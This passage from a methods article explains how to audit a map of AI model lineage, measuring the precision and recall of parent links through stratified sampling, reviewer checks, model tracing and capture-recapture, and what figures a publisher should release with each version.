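The reviewers again found 352 of 400 links correct. But half of those 400 links belong to popular models, which account for only 2% of the map. Counting each checked link as many times as the last column indicates gives the map's precision:

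(192 × 100 + 85 × 8,800 + 75 × 1,000) / 1,000,000 = 84.2%

*Governance by Evidence* (2025) uses the same kind of weights in an audit of 1,000 out of 19,405 papers listed by Crossref and OpenAlex.

The 95% margin of error in the invented example is about 6 points either way. Sampling all three strata at the same rate would reduce it to 3.6 points, but the sample would include only eight links from popular models, too few to say much about them. The auditor has to decide whether the overall figure or the comparison between strata matters more.

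Links from the same uploader aren't independent. An account that converts thousands of models with one script will probably get nearly all its links right or nearly all of them wrong, so checking 50 of them adds little to checking five. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) checked software that links terms in medical abstracts to dictionary entries. They grouped links with the same wording and checked up to five per group, which they estimate takes 29% less time than checking the same number of scattered links. But the margin of error was wider. After 2,749 checks, they estimated accuracy at 91.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points, whereas that many independent links would have given a margin of about one point.

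For a model map, the auditor could choose uploaders at random, with chances proportional to their number of links, and check up to five links from each. The share of correct links, calculated for each uploader and then averaged across uploaders, estimates the map's precision. The variation between uploaders gives the margin of error.

Martinelli and colleagues also avoid defining their strata by the linking software's output, because they worry about circularity. Using that output can still give an unbiased estimate, provided the auditor knows how many links each stratum contains. Statistics Canada typically stratifies pairs by its software's match score, which makes it easy to check more of the doubtful pairs.

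### What reviewers can treat as true

Reviewers need evidence that didn't come from the map's source. If a map copies the base_model field and reviewers look up the same field, every correctly copied link will pass, even if the uploader named the wrong model. This check can find copying errors, but it doesn't show whether the uploader's declaration is true. For this reason, Bin Adil and Aamir took the parents in LineageBench from developers' documents instead of the field.

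Developers' reports and release notes are usually the best public evidence, but they mostly cover well-known models. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026), a study of image generators, bases its family tree on model cards. That is reasonable for famous models such as the Stable Diffusion series, but for obscure models, the lineage stated on the card may be what needs checking.

Even hand-built tests can contain mistakes. Ritch ran Spanner on another team's benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, and Spanner missed two of the related pairs. For one of them, the benchmark's description gives Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of a 1.5-billion-weight Nemotron model. The model's card names DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is far more plausible because fine-tuning doesn't normally change a model's size. Ritch counted the pair as a miss but believes the label is wrong.

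For merges, the best evidence is a published recipe, the merging software's settings file that specifies which parents to combine and in what proportions. Reviewers can also check a recipe against the weights. The recipe for NeuralPipe-7B-slerp mixes two parents in proportions that change from layer to layer. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated these proportions from samples of the weights, and their estimates for the attention layers had a correlation of 0.999 with the recipe.

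Researchers can also train models themselves, so they know every parent for certain. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tests its method on model trees built for the purpose. But such tests can be too easy. A model that Ritch fine-tuned for 100 steps moved only 0.018 from its parent on Spanner's scale, compared with a median of 0.14 for the fine-tuned models in the main test.

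Institutional records, such as the university publication lists Porter used, have the advantage that somebody maintains them for other reasons and has to deal with the mistakes. The closest equivalent for models would be a developer's training logs, which should record each run's starting weights. Outsiders rarely see these logs, but a regulator might be able to request them.

Reviewers who see the map's answer first may accept it too readily, as the PatentsView reviewers may have done. The auditor can instead show two reviewers a model and a short list of possible parents, and ask them to choose separately. For author profiles, Porter allows between one and 15 minutes to investigate a doubtful attribution, although nobody has measured the actual time. At 15 minutes per link, two reviewers would need a combined 200 hours to check 400 links.

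If two reviewers check the same links and disagree on 10% of them, one reviewer is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%. These errors can matter more than sampling error. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 5% of true links and wrongly accept 5% of false ones. A measured precision of 88% would then mean a true precision of (0.88 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 92%.

Reviewers may disagree because a question has no single right answer. Reviewers for *EgoIntent* agreed 94.3% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.67. Kappa was lowest, at 0.58, when they judged whether a predicted next plan was valid, probably because several plans were plausible. In a lineage audit, a similarly low kappa might mean that the definition of a parent is unclear. If so, the auditor should revise the definition and have the links labelled again.

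Other links will remain undecided because the evidence no longer exists. If 18 of the 48 unconfirmed links in the simple random sample were undecided, precision would be 88% if all 18 were false and 92.5% if all were true. Publishing both figures is more honest than dropping the 18 and reporting 92.1%.

### Three ways to estimate recall

Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the links that the map lacks. The most reliable method is to trace the parents of a random sample of models. The sample has to come from the website's full list of models, since a model without recorded links may not be on the map. Reviewers then read each model's card, configuration file, papers and code, and compare its weights with those of many possible parents.

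Suppose an auditor traces 500 models, none of which is a merge. The auditor finds a parent for 300, establishes that 140 were trained from scratch, and can't determine the origin of the other 60. If the map has the right parent for 210 of the 300, its recall is 70%, with a Wilson interval of 65% to 75%. But if all 60 of the undetermined models have parents that the map lacks, recall is 210/360, or 58%. The uncertainty about these 60 models is larger than the sampling error, so the auditor should spend any extra time on them before enlarging the sample.

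An easier method is to collect derivations that developers have documented and count how many are on the map. This can quickly reveal a particular weakness, such as merges with missing parents. However, the result probably overstates the map's overall coverage, because well-documented models are the easiest to link. If the software used the same documents to build the map, the test mostly measures how well it extracts information from them. A low score is more informative, since a map that misses documented parents will probably miss even more of the undocumented ones.

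Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how much both have missed. Biologists use it to count animals, and statisticians use it to check censuses. If n₁ links are on the first list, n₂ are on the second and m are on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose uploaders' declarations give 400 links for a set of models, a comparison of weights gives 500, and 250 are on both lists. The estimated total is 400 × 500 / 250 = 800. The declarations therefore have an estimated recall of 50%, which is also the share of the second list they contain (250 of 500). Together the lists contain 650 links, or 81% of the estimated total.

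*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) sets out the assumptions behind this method. Both lists must cover the same fixed population, without duplicates or entries that don't belong. A link's presence on one list must not affect its chance of being on the other, and at least one list must be equally likely to include any link. The auditor must also match the two lists without errors, which *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) describes as usually necessary for an unbiased estimate.

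Model data can easily violate the matching rule. If the declarations use a parent's old address and the other list uses its new one, software may treat one link as two. Missing 50 of the 250 matches in the example would raise the estimated total from 800 to 1,000 and lower the declarations' estimated recall to 40%. False links have a similar effect because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. Both papers propose statistical corrections for matching errors, but resolving old addresses first is simpler.

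The more serious problem is that both lists tend to miss the same models. In the next example, each list finds 80% of the links for well-documented models and 20% for poorly documented ones.

| | Well documented | Poorly documented | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| True links | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| On the first list | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| On the second list | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| On both lists | 320 | 20 | 340 |
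| Estimated total | 500 | 500 | 735 |

An auditor who pooled all the models would estimate the first list's recall as 340/500, or 68%, when it is really 50%. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) describes this kind of dependence as common in public health and population studies, where it makes the estimated total too low. Estimating each group separately solves the problem in this example, but real models won't fall into such clear groups. Neither list can include a link to a parent whose developer never published or mentioned it, so the method can't count such links.

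*Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) considers the opposite kind of dependence, where appearing in one source makes an employer less likely to appear in the other. This reduces the overlap and makes the estimated total too high. A map would have this problem if its software compared weights only for models with an empty base_model field. The two sources would then have no overlap, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

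A model's configuration file and its base_model field can both name the parent, but the same program may fill in both, so they probably miss many of the same parents. Declarations and weight comparisons are a better pair, provided the software compares the weights of every model, including those with a declared parent. Even then, an auditor can't tell from the three counts whether the lists are independent. The auditor could use capture–recapture as a quick check but should base the published recall on traced models.

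### Comparing groups

An overall figure can hide large differences between groups, so the auditor should choose the important groups before sampling and check enough links in each. If only 20 of the 400 checked links belong to a group and 17 of those 20 are correct, the Wilson interval runs from 64% to 95%. When the map is used to count derived models, the most important groups are the model families being compared.

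Separate estimates of precision and recall also let the auditor correct the link count. Multiplying the number of listed links by precision gives an estimate of how many are correct, and dividing that by recall gives an estimate of the true total.

| | Links listed | Precision | Recall | Estimated true total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 150,000 | 95% | 50% | 285,000 |
| Family B | 80,000 | 90% | 25% | 288,000 |

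In this invented example, family A has nearly twice as many recorded links, but family B is slightly larger. A single correction for the whole map would not have shown this, because using the same multiplier for every group makes the totals more realistic but can't change their order. *Governance by Evidence* makes this kind of correction when it multiplies one set of automatic counts by 0.415 to allow for the errors found in its audit.

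### What to publish with the map

Users need to see the evidence behind each link. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* grades the evidence about a model's origin from 0 to 3. A passing mention of a family scores 1, a name that matches a checked list of families scores 2, and an explicit statement of the parent scores 3. A score of 2 is enough to group models by family, but only a 3 supports a claim about a particular parent. The study also recommends recording the type of each relation, so a parent isn't confused with a teacher model or a competitor.

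Bin Adil and Aamir publish the evidence for all 116 links in their map of 55 models, and anyone can rerun the comparisons. They also give each match a probability, but warn that they have tested the rankings better than the probabilities. Reviewers can test the probabilities on an audit sample. If the software gives each of 100 links a probability of 95% and reviewers confirm only 85 of them, the publisher should lower the probability stated for such links.

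A lineage map should use separate labels for models trained from scratch, models whose parent a search failed to find, and models nobody has investigated, rather than leaving the entry blank for all three. modelDNA similarly distinguishes finding no match from having too little evidence to judge. It also treats an empty base_model field as missing information, not as a contradiction.

Statistics Canada's researchers recommend giving users the share of records linked, the precision, the share of true matches missed, and a measure of how much linkage rates differ between groups. A map's publisher could provide the same four figures for the whole map with every release, along with the definition of a link and the sampling method.

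Porter warns that reprocessing can overwrite corrections to a database such as OpenAlex. The publisher can prevent this by storing each correction as dated evidence that the software must take into account in every later release. It also helps to send corrections to the original source, because every map that uses the source can then benefit. Hugging Face, for example, has asked volunteers to propose changes to model pages.

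User reports can't replace an audit, because people report only the errors they notice. OpenAlex's old correction form received 801 submissions in two years, which led to about 10,300 changes. Porter's count of OpenAlex identifiers with implausibly many institutions was more than ten times that. Correcting the errors found in an audit won't improve a large map much. If an audit of 400 links finds 48 errors, fixing them in a map of a million links has almost no effect on its precision, but a second check of the same 400 links would find no errors. Each new release therefore needs a new sample.

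Between audits, simple statistics can show when something has changed. Binette and colleagues track figures such as the average number of patents per inventor and the share of records linked to at least one other. In PatentsView, both jumped around 2021, when the team changed its software. For a model map, the publisher could track the share of models with a parent, the number of separate families and the size of the largest one. If the largest family suddenly grows, a false link may have joined two families.

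Some change is normal as developers publish new models, so the publisher should also track a fixed set of models, such as all those created before 2025. These models' true parents can't change, so any change in their links must come from a correction, new evidence or a new mistake. Reviewers can check a sample of those changes before each release.
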